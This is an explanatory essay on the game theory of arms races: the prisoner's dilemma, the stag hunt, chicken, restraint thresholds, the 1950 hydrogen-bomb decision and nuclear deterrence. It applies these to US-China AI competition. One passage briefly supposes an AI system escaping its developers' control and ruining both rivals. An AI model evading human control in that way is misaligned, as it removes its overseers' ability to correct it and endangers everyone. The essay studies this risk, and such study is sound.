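# When shared fear of catastrophe outweighs fear of losing a rivalry: the nuclear precedent and its bearing on AI

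## Two fears in a rivalry, and three games that describe them

Suppose two rival states can each build a technology that would let the first to have it dominate the other, but that might also destroy them both. Neither controls what the other does. When would self-interest alone lead one of these governments to hold back? Much of the thinking on this question comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The United States and China now face the same question as they develop advanced AI.

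A government in a rivalry has two fears. It fears losing, meaning that its rival will gain an advantage and use it against the government. That is a reason to race, or try to get ahead of the rival. It also fears shared catastrophe, a disaster that ruins both rivals, whichever of them causes it. This second fear is usually a reason for restraint, but a government that expects its rival to race anyway may decide that holding back would not make it safer.

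Political language does not distinguish fear of losing from fear of shared catastrophe. When Americans argued over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviets pulled ahead. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, quotes the supporters' reply that if the Russians got the hydrogen bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The supporters were describing fear of losing, since that catastrophe would have fallen on only one side, but the same words could describe the ruin of both.

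### Fear of being exploited and the desire to exploit

Fear of losing also tends to come mixed with a desire to exploit the rival. A state may race because it fears being exploited as the weaker party if its rival races, or because it wants the upper hand for itself. An outside observer sees the same factories and missiles in either case.

Game theorists define the two motives as differences between payoffs, not as feelings. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) defines "greed" as what a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner instead of cooperating too, and "fear" as what a player loses by cooperating with an exploiter instead of exploiting as well. Experiments have not settled which motive does more damage. Several of the studies reviewed in the paper found people more sensitive to greed, while others found that either motive could wreck cooperation.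 Kitts and colleagues doubt that the habits of individual subjects carry over to organizations.

The split matters for policy because what calms a frightened state may do nothing to restrain an ambitious one. Jervis's remedies for the fear of being exploited all reduce the harm a betrayal would do. A state that can survive being cheated need not respond to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. For this reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be better off if the Soviets protected their missiles against attack. Inspection also helps because it gives warning. Dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones helps too, because each side then risks little at each step.

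A government that wants to exploit its rival needs different treatment, and may even use its new protection as a shield for aggression. The remedy is to reduce what it can gain from a lead in weapons. A lead is less tempting if the government cannot use it to win territory or influence, or if using it would drive other states to arm. Bismarck found after 1871 that his earlier wars had left the other powers too suspicious to cooperate with him easily.

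Statesmen have misjudged a rival's motive in both directions. British governments in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited grievances and tried to satisfy them, a policy that in Jervis's judgment "helped destroy Europe". In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the treaty founding NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that anyone who felt threatened by it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet aggression, even if the Soviet Union objected out of fear.

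### How to read the games

Take two armed states, A and B, with a common border and a long enmity. Scientists in both capitals report that they could build a new weapon. Each government can race to build it or show restraint, so there are four possible outcomes, and each government ranks them from 4 (best) down to 1 (worst). In the tables below, A's ranking comes first and B's second. The numbers give only an order: a 4 is better than a 3, but not by any particular amount. (Jervis numbers the other way, with 1 as best.)

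Governments do sometimes reason like this, and sometimes they leave out a possible outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would follow if Britain built a line alone, if Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would spend money but be no worse off strategically. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off, so he favored building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and this omission was bound to make the case for racing look strong.

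Two ideas are enough to work out what happens in any of these tables. A best reply is the choice that gives a government its highest-ranked result, given the other's choice. A stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is one in which both governments are making their best reply to each other (Slantchev, *National Security Strategy* lecture notes, 2014). Neither can then do better by changing its own choice alone, though both may intensely dislike the outcome.

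### The prisoner's dilemma

In the first version of the story, the weapon is decisive and works as its builders intend. If A alone has it, A can dictate terms. If both have it, they are equal again, but poorer and closer to war. Each government therefore most prefers to race while its rival holds back, then mutual restraint, then a mutual race, and least prefers to hold back while its rival races.

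| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. The only stable outcome is for both to race, although both governments would prefer mutual restraint.

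If the game is played only once, talking and signing a treaty do not solve this problem. A will race even if it is certain that B will honor the treaty, because A does best by racing while B holds back. Inspection does not help either, unless there is a penalty for getting caught cheating. Weakening the two motives does not help as long as some of each remains, because racing is still the best reply, however small its advantage. Only a change in how the two sides rank the outcomes, or in the game itself, makes a difference. One such change is repetition, and Jervis argues that if the two sides expect to face the same choice indefinitely, the analysis comes to resemble that of the stag hunt.

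The Cold War arms race was a stag hunt if American and Soviet leaders would have stopped building weapons once they knew the other side had stopped. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use it as their example of one because neither superpower could be sure the other was not building weapons. That reason can point to a stag hunt instead, since in a prisoner's dilemma each side would build weapons even if it were sure the other was not.

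### The stag hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In Jervis's telling, a group of men can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. Jervis applies the game to states. Each state's first choice is for all to disarm. Its second is to stay armed while the others disarm, its third is an arms competition with a high risk of war, and its last is to be disarmed among armed neighbors.

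Suppose the new weapon endangers its owner as well as its target, because an accident in either country would ruin both A and B. Each would now rather neither had the weapon than have it alone. But if B is going to build it anyway, A faces the risk of an accident whatever it does, so it would rather build the weapon too than also be defenseless.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
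| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, each side's best reply is to do whatever the other does. There are two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and both governments prefer mutual restraint. Neither wants to exploit the other's restraint by racing, but each still fears being exploited in that way, and this fear is enough to produce a race.

Cooperation therefore depends on trust. Jervis suggests that a hunter may abandon his own favorite outcome because he doesn't understand the situation, loses control of himself when a rabbit runs past, or doubts another member of the group. Voicing his doubts makes matters worse, because the others then have more reason to expect him to leave the hunt, and so more reason to leave it themselves.

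How much trust A needs depends on how bad it would be to guess wrong. If we treat the rankings as real amounts and let *p* be the chance that B restrains, restraint gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. But if we suppose that being caught without the weapon means conquest, and change A's worst payoff from 1 to −10, A should hold back only if it is more than about 92 percent sure that B will too. B's intentions haven't changed, and A still likes mutual restraint best. In Jervis's example, a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and has a high level of trust in his companions.

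States face problems that Rousseau's hunters do not. A rival that is content today may not stay so, and no leader can bind a successor. States that depend on distant supplies or fear for their borders try to control areas beyond them, which alarms other states with interests there. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer also make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened any country with a coast or colonies, whatever the British intended. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told his king that a superior German fleet could lead to the conquest of Britain, while a superior British fleet posed no comparable danger to Germany. But the Germans knew that Britain could threaten their trade and colonies in any quarrel.

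### Chicken

In the last version of the story, a mutual race ends in a war that destroys both countries. The weapon is still worth having if the rival does not have it. But if B races, A would rather submit than race too and be destroyed.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each government now does best by yielding if the other races and racing if the other yields. There are again two stable outcomes, but in both one side yields while the other races, and each government wants to be the one that races. Being exploited is better than mutual ruin, so the fear of it no longer drives anyone to race, but the desire to exploit does. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sorts the three games by motive: greed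 alone in chicken, fear alone in the stag hunt, and both in the prisoner's dilemma.

In Chicken, both sides dread the same disaster above all else, but mutual restraint is not stable, because a government that is sure of its rival's caution does better by racing. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will never back down. The methods Jervis lists are binding oneself in advance, appearing irrational, interfering with communications, and pretending not to understand the danger. A government can use the benefits of cooperation as leverage in the same way, as when Charles de Gaulle won concessions by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners could not bear to lose.

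The game is dangerous even if one side is supposed to yield, because the two governments may not agree on which one. Slantchev raises this puzzle about a similar crisis game, which has two lopsided equilibria where one player submits and war never happens. Slantchev turns to mixed strategies, in which each side stands firm only with some probability. If the numbers in the table above are treated as actual values and not just rankings, each side races half the time in the mixed equilibrium. Both sides then race one time in four, and both get the outcome they rank last.

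Two states can be in any of these games, depending on how their leaders rank the outcomes. A growing fear of shared catastrophe can change that ranking.

### A short nuclear chronology

- 1945: The United States builds the first atomic bombs and drops two of them on Japan.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its own atomic bomb and ends the American monopoly.
- 1954: The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, warns that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization.
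- 1962: Soviet missiles in Cuba bring the two countries close to nuclear war.
- 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree to stop all nuclear tests except those underground.
- 1972: Washington and Moscow sign their first limits on long-range missiles and on defenses against them.
- 1985: Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declare that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.
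- 1987: Reagan and Gorbachev sign a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range.
- 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expires and leaves them, as Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, without such a limit for the first time in decades.

People invoke this history for AI because AI raises both fears. The country that gets the most powerful systems first might dominate the other, and a system that escaped its developers' control might ruin both. Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025), in *A Cold War Model for AI*, draw on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can win a nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, draws instead on the arms control agreements. He hopes Washington and Beijing will recognize that "we're all in the same boat", as Russia Matters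 quotes him in *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*.

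## When a shared loss outweighs a rival's gain

The tables in the previous section rank the outcomes but do not show how much worse one is than another. A leader can dread a shared catastrophe above everything else and still race, because it seems unlikely or the prize seems large. To find when the fear changes the leader's choice, we have to assign each outcome a value and the catastrophe a probability.

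### Two conditions for restraint

States A and B can each race for their new weapon or hold back. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and each scores 0. If one races alone, the racer gains *W* and the other loses *L*. If both race, each loses *D* from the contest itself. These payoffs apply only if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe makes the rivalry irrelevant, and each side loses *C* instead. The chance of catastrophe is *r*₁ if one side races and *r*₂ if both do.

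| | A's average result |
|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 |
| A races alone | (1 − *r*₁)*W* − *r*₁*C* |
| B races alone | −(1 − *r*₁)*L* − *r*₁*C* |
| Both race | −(1 − *r*₂)*D* − *r*₂*C* |

Suppose A expects B to hold back. A then does better to hold back too if racing alone would leave it below zero on average. This is condition one:

*r*₁*C* > (1 − *r*₁)*W*

On the left is the average harm from the risk that A would create, and on the right is the average prize.

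Now suppose A expects B to race. A lives with the risk *r*₁ whatever it does, and its own racing adds only the difference between *r*₂ and *r*₁. By racing, A also avoids being beaten, though it pays for the contest. Holding back is better under condition two:

(*r*₂ − *r*₁)*C* > (1 − *r*₁)*L* − (1 − *r*₂)*D*

A state whose rival is holding back weighs the whole danger of the technology against the benefit of winning. If the rival is racing, the state weighs only the danger it would add by racing too, which may be very small even if the total danger is enormous.

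### A worked example

Suppose that winning is worth +10, losing −10 and both sides racing −2, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if one side races and 12 percent if both do.

If B holds back, A averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1*C* by racing, or 9 − 0.1*C*. That falls below zero once *C* passes 90. If B races, A averages −9 − 0.1*C* by holding back and −1.76 − 0.12*C* by racing. Holding back is better only if 0.02*C* is more than 7.24, which means a *C* above 362. Here are A's results for three sizes of catastrophe:

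| | *C* = 50 | *C* = 200 | *C* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races alone | +4 | −11 | −31 |
| Both race | −7.76 | −25.76 | −49.76 |
| B races alone | −14 | −29 | −49 |
| The game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint always better |

On these numbers, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as losing (below 90). The catastrophe makes their race more dangerous but gives neither a reason to stop. Between 90 and 362, they are in a stag hunt, where each will hold back if it expects the other to. Above 362, or about 36 times as bad as losing, A holds back even if it is certain that B will race, because it would rather lose than add to the danger.

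Within the middle range, A needs less confidence that B will hold back as *C* rises. When *C* is 100, A should hold back only if it is at least 84 percent sure that B will too. At 200 the figure is 23 percent, and at 300 it is 6 percent. A growing fear of catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier long before restraint becomes automatic, because each side can act on weaker evidence of the other's intentions.

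Beliefs about probability matter as much as beliefs about severity. If A's leaders put the risk from racing alone at one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the loss from catastrophe has to reach 9,990 before it outweighs the same prize. So two governments could agree on how bad the disaster would be and still make opposite choices.

Both governments also have to feel the fear strongly. Suppose A puts the catastrophe at 200 and B puts it at 50. B will race whatever A does. A likes mutual restraint best, but it knows that B will race, and at 200 its best reply is to race as well. An agreement would have to bind B and convince A that B was bound. The political scientist Arthur Stein draws this conclusion about lopsided cases in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) and argues that the terms of such an agreement are likely to fall unequally on the two sides.

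All of this assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and they may not. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) calls a game "deadlock" when at least one side prefers the race, as it would be if America and the Soviet Union both preferred racing to arms control. A treaty would then have no common interest to serve. Oye passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock", before asking why the two sides missed a bargain. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states.

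A fairly small shared danger can also end a deadlock. Racing together might be worth +2 rather than −2 to governments that like what an arms race does for their industries or their hold on power. These governments prefer the race to mutual restraint only while *C* is below about 15. Above that, they share an interest in stopping, although each still has reason to cheat until *C* reaches 90.

### How much danger the second racer adds

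If the risk when both sides race rises from 12 to 20 percent and the rest of the example stays the same, the threshold against a restrained rival is still 90. Against a racing rival, A now averages −1.6 − 0.2*C* by racing, so holding back is better once 0.1*C* exceeds 7.4, or *C* exceeds 74. The threshold against a racing rival is now the lower of the two. At a *C* of 80, A gets +1 by racing alone, 0 from mutual restraint, −17 by giving way and −17.6 if both race. This is a game of chicken, in which A would give way to a determined rival but take advantage of a cautious one.

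If the risk is 10 percent whether one side races or both do, the threshold when B holds back is again 90. But if A is sure that B will race, A faces the same 10 percent risk either way. The loss from a catastrophe, *C*, then cancels out of the comparison, and racing is better for A than holding back by 7.2, however large *C* is.

But if A thinks B might hold back, *C* still counts, because A's own racing could then cause the disaster. With both risks at 10 percent and a catastrophe of 1,000, A should hold back if it sees even a 7 percent chance that B will. A government can escape this reasoning by persuading itself that its rival will certainly race. The claim that "they will build it anyway" therefore matters more to an argument for racing than any estimate of how dangerous the technology is.

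The other extreme is a disaster that can happen only if both sides race. Suppose racing alone carries no risk and racing together carries a risk of 20 percent. Once *C* is above 42, A will hold back if its rival races. But A will still race if its rival holds back, however high *C* is, because it can then win the prize without risk. This kind of disaster tends to produce a game of chicken, whereas one that a single careless builder can cause tends to produce a stag hunt.

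Another possibility is that a second racer makes everyone safer. A government may believe that a rival with a monopoly would be tempted to use its weapon, but that two armed states would deter each other. It then thinks *r*₂ is smaller than *r*₁, so the more it fears catastrophe, the more reason it has to race.

### What sort of agreement each game needs

Stein distinguishes two kinds of problems that lead states to make rules together. In a dilemma of common interests, both sides want the same outcome, but choosing independently leads them to a worse one. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In a dilemma of common aversions, both sides want to avoid a particular outcome but may disagree about what should happen instead.

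States with a common interest need what Stein calls collaboration: strict rules, with ways to watch for cheating and enforce compliance, because each state can gain by breaking the agreement. States with a common aversion can often manage with coordination, a convention that nobody wants to break once it exists. In *Why Nations Cooperate*, which reprints the article, Stein gives the example of two cars arriving at a crossing. Neither driver wants to crash or to wait. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would prevent the crash, and so would a rule that the car on the right goes first, but the Cadillac rule would always favor the same driver.

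Chicken falls between the two. Both sides want to avoid a crash, and a rule about who gives way would prevent one, but great powers do not readily agree to be the side that gives way. They can instead settle on mutual restraint, which is each side's second choice. Stein points out that this settlement does not enforce itself. Each side would still rather race while the other holds back, so they need assurances against cheating. Two states that fear the same disaster may therefore need inspection as much as two that do not.

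Stein is more optimistic about the stag hunt than the numbers above suggest. He argues that if both sides most prefer the same outcome and know each other's preferences, they will reach it with no arrangement beyond reassurance. His example is extradition, where some governments accept informal promises of reciprocity and others want a treaty. But a country that misjudges another's preferences on extradition loses only a fugitive. When a misjudgment could lead to conquest, the main difficulty is learning the other side's preferences, which it has strong reason to misrepresent.

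Stein also doubts that repeated play will help states escape a prisoner's dilemma, as it can help players in laboratory games. States can disappear, so their leaders cannot treat the game as endless, and the stakes are so high that fear of exploitation will drive them to race unless they have an agreement. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's teaching essay, goes further, arguing that if one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This is a serious objection to applying the more hopeful results about repeated play to a weapon that might be decisive. The objection is much weaker if both sides can expect to survive a round of cheating.

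### Changing the payoffs

A government does not have to wait for its fear to cross a threshold. It can try to move the threshold. Jervis concludes that cooperation is more likely when states lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when they gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if cooperation fails, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The example shows which of these changes helps against which kind of rival. Here one amount changes at a time, with the risks back at 10 and 12 percent:

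| Change | *C* needed if the rival restrains | *C* needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 362 |
| Mutual restraint is worth 5, not 0 | 40 | 362 |
| Winning is worth 5, not 10 | 45 | 362 |
| Losing costs 5, not 10 | 90 | 137 |
| Racing together costs 5, not 2 | 90 | 230 |

Raising the benefits of cooperation or reducing the gains from winning makes a state less likely to betray a restrained rival. Neither change affects a state that expects its rival to race. That state's decision depends on how much worse it is to lose than to compete.

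Jervis considers how much a state would lose by being exploited the strongest driver of the security dilemma. When it would lose little, a state can wait to see what its rival does before responding, rather than having to choose at the same moment. It can mobilize shortly before a war or even at its start. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it had the sea around it and stable politics at home, and it could stop an aggressor after he had shown his intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side and would be in grave danger by the time an enemy revealed himself, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs.

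Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and two governments can feel differently about the same neighbor. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did. In the first years after 1918 it was also willing to give up more for its security, and it kept a larger army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness. Jervis thinks this may have provoked hostility in the 1920s that France could have avoided. But he also thinks a state that seeks too little security may end up conciliating an aggressor with too few arms to stop him. Ideology also matters, because losing is less harmful when the winner has similar values and institutions. This is one reason extreme differences between governments make their conflicts worse.

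The benefits of cooperation can sometimes guarantee that a neighbor will not turn hostile. In the 1970s Ethiopia asked for assurance that the neighboring Territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join an alliance against it after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railroad between them was already the best possible guarantee, since it brought the territory revenue it could not do without. Jervis does not think this works for large economies. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before they went to war in 1941.

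Rivals have more reason to cooperate when a breakdown would be a catastrophe for both. Most statesmen know that a war sets off events they cannot predict or control, so they hesitate even when they expect a quick victory. Even a victory may bring little lasting gain. Japan won its war with China in 1895, but the diplomacy that followed deprived it of much of what it had gained. Memories of upheaval at home helped keep the peace after Napoleon, since liberals feared that large armies would bring despotism and conservatives feared that war would bring revolution.

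Jervis argues that cooperation is easiest when a state will not suffer greatly if its rival cheats but will suffer greatly in the long run if cooperation collapses. Such a state can trust its rival without much risk and has a strong reason to preserve the arrangement. An invulnerable state, by contrast, can exploit others because they have no leverage over it. Jervis thinks that a world in which defending is easier than attacking comes close to the best case for cooperation, as does mutual deterrence, in which neither side can protect itself.

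But it is not enough for losing to be tolerable and a breakdown to be severe. If the harm from losing in the example falls from 10 to 2, losing is no worse than racing together. The threshold against a racing rival then drops from 362 to 2, while the threshold against a restrained rival stays at 90. Between 2 and 90, the two states are in a game of chicken. Each would hold back to avoid a breakdown if its rival raced, but would race for the prize if its rival held back. Jervis warns that the game shifts to chicken if a breakdown becomes the worst outcome for both sides. His best case also depends on the prize being small.

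A state can also try to change its rival's expectations. Jervis advises it to play down what it could gain by cheating, stress what it gains from cooperation, and show that it expects the rival to cooperate. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also told Kennedy that the Soviets understood they could not successfully attack the United States, so Kennedy had no reason to strike first out of fear. But a state that seems to have no choice except to cooperate invites the kind of threat de Gaulle made to the Common Market. And if a state talks about how much it gains, its rival may say it should share the gains more equally.

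### When states care about the gap

Jervis recommends increasing a rival's gains from cooperation, even if the rival gets all of the new benefit. He adds in a footnote that this assumes the benefit will not make the rival better able to threaten the state later. In the 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued at length about whether states could ever safely assume that.

The argument was between realists, who hold that states must constantly guard their power because no world government protects them, and liberal institutionalists, who think international institutions can help such states cooperate. The liberals had worried mainly about cheating. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that the liberals had misunderstood the realist account of anarchy. In the realist view, a state may refuse a bargain that both sides would keep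 and that would make both richer, because its partner would gain more and might one day use the difference against it. Grieco cited Stein's article as an example of the liberal assumption that states look only at their own returns.

Grieco expressed the worry as a formula in which a state's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, so a larger *k* means the state cares more about the gap. In the example, winning brings +10 and a lead of 20 over the rival, and losing brings −10 and a deficit of 20. With *k* at one half, winning is worth +20 and losing −20. A catastrophe ruins both sides equally, so it creates no gap, and the loss stays at *C*. The thresholds rise from 90 and 362 to 180 and 812, so a catastrophe must be about twice as bad to hold back a state that cares this much about relative gains.

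In the extreme case, a state cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. Shared ruin is then no loss to it, because the two sides end up level, and it will race no matter how large *C* becomes. Few governments are like this, since even the most competitive wants to survive. But shared fear would not restrain a leader who would accept ruin as long as the enemy was no better off.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation mainly when there are only two states, or a few very unequal ones. In a larger group, a state that turns down good bargains for fear of one partner falls behind all the others that accept them. This was a strong answer for trade among many countries, but it applied less well to the United States and the Soviet Union, whose rivalry was as close to a two-player contest as world politics usually gets.

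Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the disagreement to the constraints that states face, rather than to different assumptions about what states want, as earlier writers had. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but they can use force, and a state that has gained more from cooperation can turn its advantage against the other. If it would lose little enough by fighting to make that worthwhile, the weaker partner has to worry about the gap, and cooperation fails. The same states with the same desires can cooperate when they would lose too much by fighting, because a relative gain is then of little military use.

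*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains the change by comparison with economics. A firm behaves differently as a monopolist than it does among many competitors, but economists don't conclude that it has stopped wanting profit. In the same way, the essay explains a state's concern for relative gains by how dangerous its surroundings are. It also takes from Wagner the view that states mostly bargain over things like territory, where one side can get more only if the other gets less. When India and China agreed in 1993 to respect their existing border, for example, India accepted less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. Avoiding a shared catastrophe is different, because neither side escapes at the other's expense. But one side can get better terms of restraint only if the other gets worse ones, so two states can agree completely on the need to avoid ruin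 and still fight over who gives up which weapons.

In Powell's argument, the fear of catastrophe works in two ways. A catastrophic war means a large *C*, and it also reduces *W* and *L* because neither side can benefit from a lead by fighting. Both effects lower the thresholds. The second effect depends on a state having to fight a war to use its advantage. If it could disarm its rival at a stroke, or frighten it into submission, the cost of a long war would not protect the rival. The argument also doesn't apply in the same way to a technology whose danger comes from a laboratory accident, because a lead is just as useful to a state that escapes the accident.

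In *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein is pessimistic about arms control. He accepts that arms races are fundamentally competitive and thinks arms control can resolve one when one state is prepared to accept a somewhat inferior position. Few governments will do that unless they believe that being behind is safe.

### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–50

In the autumn of 1949 the American government had to decide whether the country would be safe if it fell behind the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb in August, and several American scientists and officials wanted a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super", which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October and recommended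 against the program.

The committee's reasons bear on both conditions. Six members wrote that the dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage the weapon could bring, which nearly restates condition one. They also wrote that if the Soviets built the weapon anyway, the large existing American stock of atomic bombs could deliver a comparable reprisal. In Jervis's account, the program's advocates refused to rely on this margin of safety. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

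In the example's terms, the main strategic disagreement was about *L*, the harm from losing the rivalry. Nobody in 1949 assigned numbers like these, but if *L* is 2, as the committee's confidence in its margin might suggest, a catastrophe of just 2 is enough to make restraint the better reply to a racing rival. If *L* is 50, the catastrophe has to be larger than 2,162. So two advisers who equally feared what hydrogen bombs would do to the world could still have given the president opposite advice.

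They also disagreed about how an American program would affect the danger. The committee's majority thought building the weapon would open the way to destruction with no natural limit. Advocates thought a Soviet monopoly was the greater danger and an American bomb would protect against it. On that view, a second country building the weapon reduces the risk, and the weapon's destructiveness is a reason to have one.

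Two members of the committee, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build the weapon, which is close to the solution of a stag hunt. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and that its atomic bombs would give it the means to respond. This is Jervis's sequence of waiting, seeing and then responding, which requires both warning of a violation and enough of a military margin to respond after it. The proposal would have appealed to a president who thought the Soviets might agree and that the United States could risk a short delay.

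Harry Truman thought neither, and on January 31, 1950, he ordered work on the weapon to go ahead. By the usual account of his last meeting with his advisers, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and concluded that he had no choice. A government reasons this way when it is sure its rival will race and thinks condition two fails. The decision does not prove that Truman weighed the catastrophe and found it too small, since he could have made the same choice without considering it, or because he thought an American bomb would prevent it. The committee's case was also partly moral. Its members objected to a weapon that would kill civilians on such a scale whoever won, and a calculation of self-interest leaves that objection out.

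The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of a different design in August 1953. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later concluded that the United States could have waited for the Soviet test before starting its own program without putting itself in serious danger. His conclusion supports the committee's estimate of *L*. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, gave evidence against the hope of a pledge. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, condition one failed in Moscow, and the United States would have been holding back alone.

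## Why nuclear war came to have no winner

In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, so a nuclear war would have been a catastrophe only for its enemy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but for years it had few bombs and few ways of getting them to America. Hydrogen bombs made each weapon far more destructive, but they did not by themselves make a nuclear war ruinous for both sides. That happened only in the second half of the 1960s, when each side had weapons that would survive the other's attack.

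The United States was the first to be able to destroy its rival even after a surprise attack. In 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, it had over 6,000 warheads in its strategic forces and the Soviet Union had about 300, according to Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*. With their missiles in Cuba, the Soviets could in theory have destroyed 80 to 85 percent of America's strategic weapons in a surprise attack, but the rest could still have destroyed the Soviet Union.

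The Soviets then put more of their missiles in hardened underground silos, spread far apart. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* estimated that they had about 170 to 220 of these launchers in 1966 and projected 465 to 550 by 1968. An American assessment from about 1968, held by the National Security Archive, estimates that in early 1965 the Soviets could have killed 25 to 35 million Americans after absorbing an American attack. Three years later, the change had raised that estimate to 80 to 100 million.

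### From a first strike to retaliation

A state has a second-strike capability if it can destroy an attacker after absorbing the first blow. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) explained why this capability matters more than the size of an arsenal. He compared nuclear rivals to gunfighters in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, but the one who drew first lived, so each had a reason to shoot simply because the other might. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

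The gunfighters face a stag hunt, and so do two nuclear states with vulnerable forces. A false alarm could start a war that neither wants. Forces that can survive a first strike remove the reason to hurry, which is why some American analysts wanted the Soviets to protect their missiles.

A first strike could destroy most of an enemy's missiles and still bring disaster on the attacker. Suppose A has 1,000 missiles, each with a one-megaton warhead, and B strikes first and destroys 850 of them. If a fifth of the remaining 150 fail to work and B's defenses stop another 20, then 100 reach their targets. Pentagon analysts estimated in the 1960s that 100 such warheads would kill about 37 million Soviet citizens, which would be one of the worst disasters in history.

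This is why Schelling thought that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. He also showed that larger arsenals can be harder to disarm. In his example, the defender needs 100 missiles left over to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's:

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
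|---|---|---|
| 200 | One half | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Three quarters | More than 800 |
| 800 | Seven eighths | More than 2,400 |

If each side had 200 missiles, a state that secretly built a few more could hope to disarm its rival, but at 800 each it would need three times as many as the rival had, which would be hard to hide. Schelling warned that this example was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show that cutting weapons can make a first strike easier, depending on which weapons are cut and how many are left.

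Deterrence is weakest at the decision to retaliate. By the time A has to make that decision, deterrence has failed, and killing millions of people in B's cities will not bring back A's dead. B might therefore doubt that A would retaliate. But B would have to be very confident of this before attacking, since even a small chance of retaliation can outweigh what B would gain by winning.

### How much destruction was enough

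McNamara's Pentagon tried to quantify the damage that would deter the Soviet Union, and called the ability to inflict it after a surprise attack "assured destruction". The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* set an early standard of killing 55 million people, about a quarter of the Soviet population, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. McNamara admitted there that nobody could say precisely how much damage was enough, but he thought this much would be intolerable to any industrial nation.

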